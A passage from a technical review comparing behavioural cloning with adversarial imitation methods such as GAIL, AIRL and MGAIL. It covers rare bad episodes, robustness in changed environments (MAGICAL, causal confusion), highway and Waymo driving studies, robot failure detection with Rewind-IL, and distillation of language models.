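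Their explanation is that a single mismatch with the expert can produce a very large update as the action distribution narrows towards a deterministic policy. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of an action a changes with μ at the rate (a − μ)/σ². If a is 0.1 above the mean, this rate is 0.4 when σ is 0.5, but 1,000 when σ is 0.01. They propose limiting the size of the reward to prevent such large updates.

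On this account, a GAIL policy may need some spread to train reliably, which would make its spread a poor guide to how uncertain the expert's behaviour is. The evidence for this mechanism is limited. The proof treats a deterministic policy as the limit of ever narrower bell curves, but the deterministic algorithms in the experiment compute their updates differently. Orsini and colleagues found that deterministic and random policies performed similarly when both reused old trials, although they focused on the best configurations, which would hide occasional failures. The divergent runs had a million expert data points, so a shortage of demonstrations did not cause the divergence.

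### Rare bad episodes

A policy with a good average return can still occasionally fail badly. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) measured this in *RAIL* by averaging over the worst 10% of episodes. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), is a modified version of GAIL. They used Ho and Ermon's published experts and the same numbers of demonstrations as in Ho and Ermon's best results, which were 18 for Reacher, 240 for Humanoid and 25 for the other robots.

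| Task | Expert's worst 10% | GAIL's worst 10% | RAIL's worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.34 | −13.25 | −9.41 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's bad episodes were worse than the expert's on every task except Walker. RAIL adds a penalty for the trajectories that the discriminator scores as least like the expert's, and this improved the worst episodes on all five tasks. The averages are imprecise because each covers only five episodes, the worst 10% of 50.

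These figures are hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's. Their GAIL policy for Hopper, trained on 25 trajectories, averaged a return of 3,561 with a standard deviation of only 3 across 50 episodes, whereas Santara and colleagues' GAIL policy scored below 1,758 in a tenth of its episodes. Some training runs may produce much more reliable policies than others, or the two groups may have evaluated their policies differently. In either case, a single consistent GAIL policy is not good evidence that the method is reliable.

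Santara and colleagues did not test BC, but Ho and Ermon's standard deviations suggest that it was less consistent than GAIL in their experiments. On HalfCheetah with 25 trajectories, BC's average return was 3,719 with a standard deviation of 1,856, while GAIL's was 4,840 with a standard deviation of 95. On Humanoid with 240 trajectories, the standard deviation was 3,601 for BC and 61 for GAIL. GAIL was much less consistent on Walker with four trajectories, the smallest number tested, where its average return was 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848.

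### Measuring the action distributions directly

Ho and Ermon, Ghasemipour and colleagues, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank all compared BC with adversarial methods by return. None of them reported the policies' entropy or calibration, or the probability the policies gave to held-out expert actions. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's experiments, each policy's bell curve over actions had the same width in every state, so the policy could not become more uncertain in unfamiliar states, whichever method trained it.

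Li and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They measured the squared difference between the expert's actions and those of BC and ValueDice, and found that the two learners were closely related. However, this measure compares only one action per state, and ValueDice learned from recorded demonstrations without interacting with the environment, so the result does not carry over to GAIL.

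The missing measurement would be fairly easy in these simulators. When the expert is a trained program, like Ghasemipour and colleagues' SAC agents, its exact action distribution is available in any state. Researchers could train BC and GAIL on the same few trajectories, with the same kind of policy network, and calculate each policy's KL divergence from the expert. They would need to test both states from new expert episodes and states each learner reaches, since a policy may be well calibrated on the expert's route and overconfident elsewhere. Running the test with and without GAIL's entropy bonus would show how much of the spread in its policy comes from that bonus.

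## Tests in changed environments

A policy can score well in the demonstration environment without having learned the task. If a block always starts in the same corner, a robot that drives forwards for three seconds and then turns left does as well as one that responds to the block's position. Researchers can distinguish these policies by training a policy in one environment, freezing it and running it in another. Changing the environment, unlike covariate shift within one environment, produces unfamiliar states even if the policy has made no mistakes.

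### The MAGICAL benchmark

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares frozen BC and GAIL policies on eight tasks in a two-dimensional world, where a small robot with a gripper moves among coloured blocks and goal regions. In the easiest task, the robot drives into a goal region. In the others, it handles blocks, for example by pushing one into the opposite corner, lining several up or sorting them by colour.

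Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task with a keyboard, always from the same starting state, and gave each learner ten of them. The policies received the last four camera frames and chose among 18 combinations of driving, turning and gripping. GAIL also trained for a million steps in the demonstration environment. Each trained policy then ran 100 times in every test environment, scoring 1 for perfect performance and 0 for doing nothing.

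The table gives the mean scores. The rows for friction, the number of blocks and everything at once are averages of the scores for individual tasks.

| What changes | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Positions, by up to 5% of their range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Shapes of the blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Everything at once | 0.19 | 0.19 |
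| Whole layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Number of blocks, with their shapes, colours and positions | 0.08 | 0.09 |

(Changing everything looks easier than changing the layout only because the rows cover different tasks. Pushing a block into the corner, where both methods did well, has no layout test.)

GAIL scored higher in most of the tests, but BC handled new colours better. Both lost most of their score when the layout changed.

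The scores behind these averages vary widely across tasks. In the original setting, GAIL scored 0.99 at pushing a wrongly coloured block out of its region, where BC scored 0.62, but BC was better at lining up blocks, by 0.48 to 0.33. Both methods did poorly at sorting by colour even in the original setting, with 0.16 for BC and 0.12 for GAIL, so that task provides almost no evidence about transfer. GAIL's lead in new layouts comes from four tasks, and the two methods scored the same on the other three. BC's lead on colour is more consistent, covering six of the eight tasks.

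### Memorised motions, camera views and image changes

Some policies had memorised a movement. In the task with the wrongly coloured block, the robot drove a similar forward arc wherever it started. In two other tasks it sometimes drove to the side of a block that had moved slightly. When a block or region had a new colour, robots often froze or set off in the wrong direction.

The camera view sometimes mattered more than the learning method. By default, the image is centred on the robot and turns with it. On one task, policies with this view learned to turn until the goal region was in the middle of the image and then drive forwards, which also works when the region has moved. GAIL scored 0.71 on this task in new layouts. With a fixed view of the whole workspace it scored only 0.08, but its score with new colours rose from 0.40 to 0.95. Over all eight tasks, the fixed view almost removed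 BC's advantage on colour, with scores of 0.42 for BC and 0.39 for GAIL. GAIL's difficulty with new colours therefore depends on the networks' input.

Toyer and colleagues also used *data augmentation*, randomly shifting each training image by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees, adding noise and slightly altering the colours. Without augmentation, BC's score after small changes of position fell from 0.56 to 0.37, while its score in new layouts hardly changed (0.14 and 0.12). GAIL needed augmentation even in the original setting, where it scored 0.72 with augmentation and 0.44 without.

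Almost all of BC's benefit came from the shifts and rotations. The colour changes altered hue by at most about 9 degrees, which was probably too little to teach a policy to ignore the difference between a red block and a blue one.

A version of GAIL with a gradient penalty on its discriminator scored 0.42 in the original setting, 0.14 in new layouts, 0.10 with new colours and 0.33 with new shapes. On the seven tasks with a layout test, this version and ordinary GAIL each kept about a third of their original score, so the smoother discriminator did not make the policy more robust here. This is limited evidence about smoothness, because the version also replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another distance, and Toyer and colleagues tried only one weight for the penalty.

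### Cues that accompany the expert's action

A clone can copy an expert accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake because the light is on. If the dashboard is hidden, the clone has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

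Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time, in stretches of 20 steps, and the light shows whether the brake was on one step earlier. A clone that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver on 198 of every 200 steps. It is wrong only on the first step of each stretch and the first step after it. When the clone itself drives, it never brakes, because the light can't come on until it has braked.

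A clone that learns probabilities from the light alone does no better. It gives braking a probability of 0.95 when the light is on and 1/180 when it is off. Both figures match the recordings exactly, so the clone is perfectly calibrated on the driver's data. If it samples its actions, it brakes about as often as the driver, but at moments unrelated to pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks, Mountain Car and Hopper, and three Atari games. For comparison, they gave other clones random noise or an unmarked image instead. All the clones had almost no error on held-out expert data. Those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the loss on held-out data and the score in the game.

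This can happen even when the environment stays the same, because the cue stops being useful as soon as the learner's own actions produce it.

GAIL trains by running its own policy in the environment. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is already on never starts braking, so the car soon reaches states the expert avoids, and the discriminator can penalise the policy for relying on the light. On Hopper, de Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between GAIL's training curves with and without the previous action as an input, and they conclude that GAIL does not suffer from this causal confusion. However, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do well on Hopper, and it never rose above chance on the Atari games.

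This protection lasts only while the cue behaves as it did during training. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, trained BC and GAIL on four thinned trajectories and then changed the cue at test time. In one test, random noise replaced the previous action. In another, an input flag that had switched on above a certain speed during training stayed off. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

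| Policy and test | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, no added cue | 127 | −359 | 153 |
| BC, previous action replaced by noise | 209 | −297 | 160 |
| BC, speed flag off | 203 | −409 | 91 |
| GAIL, no added cue | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| GAIL, previous action replaced by noise | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |
| GAIL, speed flag off | 1,733 | 2,492 | 2,628 |

GAIL lost much of its return in both tests, which qualifies de Haan and colleagues' conclusion. It still did better than BC, but BC had already failed in the unchanged environments, so these figures don't show which method is more sensitive to a misleading cue.

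Qi and colleagues also added random noise to the motors of robots trained without a cue. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cut GAIL's return by 61% on Hopper and 27% on HalfCheetah. Adding noise to the demonstrations during training made little difference on either robot.

Their remedy is to keep the discriminator after training. At each step, the robot samples a few actions from the GAIL policy, simulates the result of each, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. With the speed flag off, this gave returns of 3,642, 5,465 and 4,527, all higher than ordinary GAIL achieved without a cue. The discriminator and the simulator evidently supplied useful information that the frozen policy did not use. The method needs a simulator of the original environment and a policy with some randomness, since identical samples would leave nothing to choose between.

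Other remedies try to identify the misleading inputs:

- De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden and then try out different subsets in the environment. This took tens of episodes on Mountain Car and Hopper.
- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use control over the starting state to decide which inputs to hide.
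- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that receive several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. It requires no access to the environment.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking.

More demonstrations from the same source may not help. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) study experts who act on something, such as the severity of a patient's illness, that the learner receives only through a noisy measurement. If a second hospital calibrates its devices differently, the relation between the measurement and the doctor's action changes. They show that BC can then have a systematic error that doesn't vanish as the number of recordings grows, whether the clone uses or ignores the measurement.

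### Discriminators that use irrelevant features

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator can also rely on misleading cues. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. The discriminators received observations but no actions.

Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the robot from the human by whether the arm lifts the block. As the robot improves, that difference shrinks, and the discriminator relies increasingly on other differences between the two sets of images. If it assigns D = 0.01 to every image from the robot, the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.01 whether the robot lifts the block or drops it, so the reward no longer helps the policy improve.

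Adding two irrelevant blocks to the scene was enough to cause this. The discriminator memorised their starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and used them to identify the human's episodes perfectly. BC performed about as well with the extra blocks as without them, though it only partly solved the lifting task.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Żołna and colleagues started the robot's practice episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, GAIL improved considerably. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations and ran the trained discriminator on them. Its output was close to 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified a human expert's behaviour as the robot's. A GAIL system can therefore contain a badly overconfident discriminator even if its policy is not overconfident.

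Both experiments used a version of GAIL that ends practice episodes early once the robot seems to be succeeding. Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, adds a constraint that penalises the discriminator for telling human from robot in the first ten frames of each episode, when neither has done anything useful. Without extra blocks, the two methods earned about 155 and 165 of a possible 200 points within 12 hours of training. With the extra blocks, TRAIL earned about 180 and the other method about 30. TRAIL also needed data augmentation, and earned only about 10 without it.

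Żołna and colleagues also tried spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply a network's output can change. It helped slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator has to respond to the position of the block that matters, and a general smoothness constraint doesn't distinguish that block from the others. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same problem and proposes a penalty meant to favour features whose relation to the expert label stays stable.

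Unlike the failures in MAGICAL, this failure occurs during training. The policy never learns the task properly, even in its training environment.

### Retraining with a learned reward

A frozen policy can use only what it has already learned when the environment changes. A robot that can practise in the new environment needs only a reward that still describes the task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn such a reward from the demonstrations.

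GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable for this because it ideally ends up at one half everywhere. AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function. When training ends with D = 0.5 and a policy equal to the expert's, f must equal log π_E(a | s). If f can be any function of state and action, it therefore rewards the robot for repeating the expert's choices. In a maze where the expert always went left around a wall, it keeps rewarding left turns after the wall has moved.

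Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The difference of h terms can represent bonuses for progress along the expert's route. Such bonuses don't affect which policy is best in the original environment, but they can mislead the robot in another one. After training, Fu and colleagues discard h and retrain with g, which depends only on the state. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are linked in a certain way. A reward for saving fuel or sounding the horn depends on the action, so it falls outside this guarantee.

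"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests whether a reward learned by AIRL on an intact simulated four-legged robot can train a new policy after the two front legs are shrunk and disabled. The robot learned to turn towards its goal and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. Retraining with the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward was useful but far from perfect. A GAIL policy that had been nearly optimal on the intact robot, used without retraining, scored −58.8 and did not move forwards. In a maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

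The frozen GAIL policy had no practice with the disabled legs, so this comparison doesn't show that AIRL's policies are more robust when frozen. Practice alone was not enough, since another method that learns a reward scored about −44 after retraining. Toyer and colleagues object that the goal in such tests is trivial, because the robot only has to run forwards. In the original environment, making the reward depend only on the state cut AIRL's return on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892.

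### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent robustness tests mostly cover large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically pretrain these models on large datasets, then fine-tune them by cloning demonstrations of the test tasks. The models have trained on far more data than a policy that learns from ten trajectories, and the tests don't include GAIL.

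*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven features of a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A model called OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of the changed tasks overall. A fine-tuned variant, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6%, with large differences between the kinds of change:

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT's success rate |
|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 88.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% |
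| Image noise | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 74.2% |
| Camera position | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% |

Newer models do better, but they still succeed less often when the environment changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on the same benchmark and found average success rates of 58% after camera changes and 60% after changes to the robot. Performance on the unchanged tasks was a poor guide to robustness. The model that scored best on those tasks fell to 73.9% across all the changes, while a model that had ranked below several others did best, at 85.3%. *ΔWAM* (2026) raised the overall rate to 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, but new viewpoints remained a problem.

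*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar contrast in tests on a real robot. Dimming the room from about 300 to 27 lux reduced successes from 49 to 46 out of 50. With the camera rotated by about 13 degrees, the policy succeeded 11 times out of 50, even though it received a reference demonstration filmed from the new angle.

The simulated tests in *RoboLab* (2026) gave a similar result for lighting, with success rates of 90–100% even when the brightness changed 500-fold. Success usually depended on keeping the camera on the robot's wrist close to its normal position, but the external camera could be moved further. Moving a camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room, so the same visual pattern requires a different movement.

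A policy may appear robust to darkness because its camera compensates for the change. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), four cloned policies on a real arm showed no detectable loss of performance when the room became 11.5 times darker, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of ten percentage points. The front camera had adjusted automatically, so the average brightness of its images changed by only 3% and the policies never received a dark image.

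Policies handle new viewpoints poorly partly because of how their networks are designed. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that policies generalise better if they keep detailed information from each part of the image and if the component that chooses actions is also involved in geometric reasoning. A policy built this way and trained in simulation also worked on a real robot with randomly placed cameras.

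### Did confidence predict failure?

The results above mostly record what the robots achieved, not how certain their policies were when they failed. Toyer and colleagues did not measure entropy or calibration, and they held out no demonstrations for checking the policies' probabilities. When a robot froze, its policy may have given a high probability to staying still, or it may have switched between opposing movements to which it gave about equal probability.

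The MAGICAL clones would also have been hard to compare with the demonstrators. They initially got stuck where the demonstrators most often did nothing, so Toyer and colleagues deleted the "do nothing" steps from BC's training data, but not from GAIL's. A clone trained on the edited data should give "do nothing" less probability than the demonstrators did.

The closest evidence on confidence comes from a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite. It compared two cloned policies in a realistic video game, one of which also received the car's recent path. The experiment measured each policy's *perplexity* on held-out expert actions, which is lower when the policy gives those actions more probability.

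| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on expert data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy that gave the expert's actions more probability (lower perplexity) drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to misleading cues in the car's history. Perplexity was measured on states the expert had visited, so it doesn't show whether either policy became less certain just before a collision.

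Disagreement between policies might give a better warning. In the brake-light example, a clone that relies on the light and one that relies on the view ahead agree on nearly all the recordings but disagree when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off. In one version of their remedy, de Haan and colleagues ask the expert about the states where policies with different inputs hidden disagree most. This worked on Mountain Car and Hopper with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but asking the expert was ineffective on the Atari games. They used disagreement only to choose the questions and did not test whether it predicts failure.

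## Evidence from driving, robots and language models

Applied studies usually have plenty of demonstrations, and they often change the network, its inputs and the training method at the same time. They are therefore better at showing which failures matter in practice than at isolating causes. Some also measure what the benchmark experiments mostly left out, such as how smoothly a policy steers and whether a robot can detect that it is failing.

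### Highway traffic

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained BC and GAIL policies on recordings of traffic on two Californian highways. The recordings cover only 45 minutes on each road, but they show many cars at once. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, review and extend this experiment.

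Each policy outputs a bell curve over acceleration and turn rate ten times per second, with a learned mean and width, and samples an action from it. In each test, a policy took over one car for ten seconds while the other cars repeated their recorded movements, braking only to avoid hitting it from behind. Kuefler and colleagues ran 1,000 such scenes 20 times each.

A BC policy had the lowest position error for about the first two seconds. Its error then built up, while GAIL's cars followed more stable paths. GAIL's policies also collided less often, and only they and a hand-written controller stayed on the road for long stretches. The GAIL policy with memory came closest to the human rates of lane changes, collisions and off-road driving. It matched the rate of hard braking less well because it rarely took extreme actions.

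The test favoured GAIL, which had been trained in the same simulator. It also exaggerated the number of collisions, because the recorded cars could not fully react to the learner. Even the hand-written controller, which should never collide, collided about as often as GAIL.

This experiment also provides direct evidence against the common view about smoothness. Kuefler and colleagues found that the GAIL policy with a memory alternated between small left and right turns on straight stretches, where a human holds the wheel still. It reproduced the human distributions of turn rate and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) poorly, whereas the BC policy with a memory did reasonably well on both. The GAIL policy may alternate because it samples from a bell curve that is too wide or because the curve's mean jumps between similar states, and the results do not distinguish the two. Kuefler and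 colleagues suggest penalising the alternation in the reward.

A policy can match the expert's actions overall and still drive badly. A much simpler policy ignored the road and drew every action from one fixed bell curve fitted to the recordings. Its distributions of speed, acceleration and turn rate were very close to the human ones, but it drove straight ahead and often crashed.

GAIL's advantage shrank when the traffic changed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a policy on one car, then let it control more and more of the cars on the road. The surrounding cars no longer moved as they had in training, and the policy's position error rose rapidly. Performance declined much more slowly when they trained a single shared policy on up to 100 cars at once. Explicit penalties for collisions, hard braking and leaving the road reduced all three further, but these penalties give the learner information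 that the demonstrations don't contain.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an experiment with four driving styles on a simulated oval track, using 960 five-second demonstrations. GAIL preserved a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average driver. A cloned policy that received a code for the style kept to a suitable speed but eventually left the road. They attribute GAIL's drift to mode seeking, though one would expect a mode-seeking policy to settle on one style instead of averaging them.

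### Combining cloning with GAIL on city streets

*Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) describes policies that the self-driving company Waymo trained with model-based GAIL (MGAIL) on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Ordinary GAIL estimates from many trials how a change in the policy would affect the reward. MGAIL calculates this by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion, which gives a less noisy training signal. One version also used BC's loss, with half the weight of the adversarial loss.

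The table shows results for 18,593 ten-second scenes in which the car could take more than one route. Each policy received as input a route to follow, either the expert's or a different one.

| Route | Result | BC | MGAIL | MGAIL and BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | Success | 92.2% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| Expert's | Collision | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Expert's | Off-road | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Different | Success | 80.3% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
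| Different | Collision | 11.1% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Different | Off-road | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

On the expert's routes, BC left the road about as rarely as MGAIL, unlike in the highway study, but collided nearly four times as often. On different routes, BC's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, MGAIL's by 8 and the combination's by 7. The combination performed better than MGAIL alone, which suggests that the two losses are partly complementary.

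Replayed traffic distorted these tests too. In a separate set of busier scenes with different routes, letting nearby cars react cut BC's collision rate from 32% to 17% and the combined policy's from 14% to 7%, without changing their ranking. An overall success rate can also hide a large difference in the rarest and most serious failures. In a larger sample of ordinary driving, the combined policy succeeded almost as often as the expert (98.2% against 98.6%), but it collided in 0.77% of scenes and the expert in 0.05%.

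In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) sorted Waymo's scenes by how likely a collision was. They trained policies on the hardest 10% of scenes (400,000) or the hardest 1% (40,000), and tested them on other scenes from the hardest 1%. With the smaller training set, BC's failure rate rose from 5.8% to 7.7%, while MGAIL's hardly changed, at 4.2%. This fits the claim that adversarial training needs less data, but 40,000 scenes still amount to 111 hours of driving. The policies also differed in design as well as training method. The BC policy chose from 217 combinations of steering and acceleration, whereas MGAIL used the design of Bronstein and colleagues, which outputs a mixture of bell curves.

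Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of MGAIL, of which 16 were clipping collisions, where the car's side touched something as it drove past. They suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because nothing penalises collisions explicitly. The discriminator's smoothness may also contribute, because passing a parked car with 5 cm to spare and scraping it by 5 cm are nearly identical states, and a discriminator whose output changes slowly gives them nearly the same reward.

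Lu and colleagues' own method combines BC with reinforcement learning on a simple reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road's edge. It reduced the failure rate on the hardest scenes to 2.6%. Reinforcement learning on that reward alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, with many actions at the limits of the permitted range. Adding BC's loss moderated these extremes and made the overall distribution of actions similar to that of human drivers.

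The choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, trained the combined policy on different parts of a dataset of over 5 million scenes. Training on a random tenth of the data gave a collision rate of 1.50%, close to the 1.46% from the full dataset. The easiest tenth gave 4.15% and the hardest tenth 1.23%. About half of the scenes they inspected contained no other moving road user, so most additional recordings taught the policy little about avoiding other moving road users.

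### Driving research in 2025 and 2026

A cloned policy can predict the expert's actions accurately and still drive poorly. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) describes one that had a low error on held-out data but performed poorly when it controlled the car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) identifies one such failure, in which a clone does not brake for a slowing car ahead because the dangerous moments before a stop are rare in its training data. The clone's average speed in collisions was 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for a similar policy trained through simulated practice.

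Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, isolate the training method better than most driving studies, because they trained the same small network in four ways. One was BC and another was AIRL, the adversarial method that learns a reward. The third was Lu and colleagues' combination of BC and reinforcement learning. The last was reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed:

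r = w exp(−α d/m) + (1 − w) exp(−β |v − v_E|).

Here d is the distance from the human's position at that moment, m is how far the human moved in the last step, and v and v_E are the two speeds. The constants w, α and β set the weight and strictness of each part. Dividing by m allows larger position errors at higher speeds. The table gives overall driving scores on one of their three test sets, where 100 is the maximum.

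| Training method | Replayed traffic | Traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| BC and reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Fixed distance reward | 90.4 | 86.5 |

AIRL clearly beat BC in reactive traffic and on both other test sets, but its training was unstable, even with a gradient penalty on the discriminator. The fixed reward, which uses no discriminator, did far better than AIRL. This suggests that much of the benefit of adversarial imitation comes from practising in the environment, which is consistent with Ghasemipour and colleagues' emphasis on the states a policy visits.

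The BC score is weaker evidence about cloning in general, because another cloned planner, with a larger diffusion network and augmented training data, scored 89.9 and 82.8 on the same tests. The shared network in this comparison also received the car's own speed and steering angle. Such inputs lowered the diffusion planner's score by nearly 10 points, probably because it learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, but they helped the policy trained with the fixed reward.

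### Why robots mostly learn by cloning

Cloning is a practical way to teach a robot arm to handle objects because it requires neither a reward nor practice on the robot. GAIL does need practice, which is probably the main reason adversarial training is rare on real hardware. At 30 commands per second, the 3 million interactions that Li and colleagues consider typical for simulated walking would take 28 hours of continuous movement, and the 25 million that Ho and Ermon used for Hopper would take more than nine days. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each attempt, and an untrained policy may damage them or the robot. By comparison, Wagenmaker and colleagues' real arm made only 100 practice attempts per task.

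A discriminator that receives camera images can also come to rely on irrelevant details, as it did in Żołna and colleagues' experiments.

Cloned policies still fail when a dropped object or missed grasp takes them into unfamiliar states. One response is to add a detector that monitors the policy while it runs. The detector cannot always use the policy's own probabilities, because some policies don't output them. ACT, a widely used design, outputs only a single plan for the next several actions.

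### How Rewind-IL detects and repairs failures

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how consistent successive plans are. At each step, the policy makes a new plan that overlaps with its earlier ones. The detector's score is the mean squared difference between the new plan and the combined earlier plan over the steps they share. For example, if the combined earlier plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm in the next three steps, a new plan of 10.1, 11.1 and 12.1 cm gives a score of 0.01. If the cup slips and the new plan is 8, 7 and 6 cm, the score is 18.7.

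The argument for this score relies on the policy being smooth near the demonstrations. If its Lipschitz constant there is L and the observation changes by at most ε between steps, the plan changes by at most about Lε, so the score stays below about L²ε². In unfamiliar states the policy may respond more steeply or switch to another way of doing the task, which raises the score. But a clone can also keep making the same wrong plan, which gives a low score, and Zheng and colleagues note that policies often continue with self-consistent actions after a failure.

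*Conformal prediction* sets the alarm threshold using only examples of normal behaviour. The system collects n scores from successful attempts and sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms. With 9,999 scores and α = 0.001, the threshold is the 9,990th score. If a new normal score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 0.001.

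Two things weaken this guarantee. Zheng and colleagues pool the scores of all time steps from ten successful attempts, although neighbouring steps are far from independent, and the guarantee applies to single steps, not whole attempts. A 20-second attempt has 600 steps, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of successful attempts would trigger one. In the experiments only about 2% did, so the evidence for the detector comes from those results rather than from the guarantee. Accuracy also depended heavily on α. Averaged over failed and successful attempts, it was 95% with α = 0.001 but 51%, about the same as guessing, with α = 0.05.

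Zheng and colleagues tested the system on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, each learned from 50 demonstrations. The detector caught 92% of failures, but only half of those in towel folding. Another method, FAIL-Detect, caught 91% but raised false alarms in 34% of successful attempts, because it compares the policy's state with a fixed record of normal runs and reacts to harmless variation. The detection rates are probably based on few failures, since the base policy failed in only four to nine of 20 undisturbed attempts per task.

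After an alarm, the robot moves back to its last checkpoint, such as the moment just after a successful grasp, and starts again with an empty plan. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, identifies these checkpoints beforehand in the demonstration videos. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. In the disturbed attempts, a person interfered until part of the task had failed.

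| System | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| New detector, return to checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect, return to checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| New detector, back up until the score is normal | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Most of the improvement came from returning to a checkpoint. Backing up only until the score fell left the robot on the path that had led to the failure. The cloned policy could usually finish the task once it was back in a familiar state, so its failures after disturbances came more from an inability to recover than from a lack of skill at the task.

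### Language models trained against a discriminator

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt and the response so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the loss is the usual one for BC. Researchers call training on responses from a stronger model, the teacher, *sequence-level distillation*. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard method when only the teacher's text is available. Gao's argument about hidden knowledge also applies here, because a student may learn to state facts as confidently as the teacher without having all of the teacher's knowledge.

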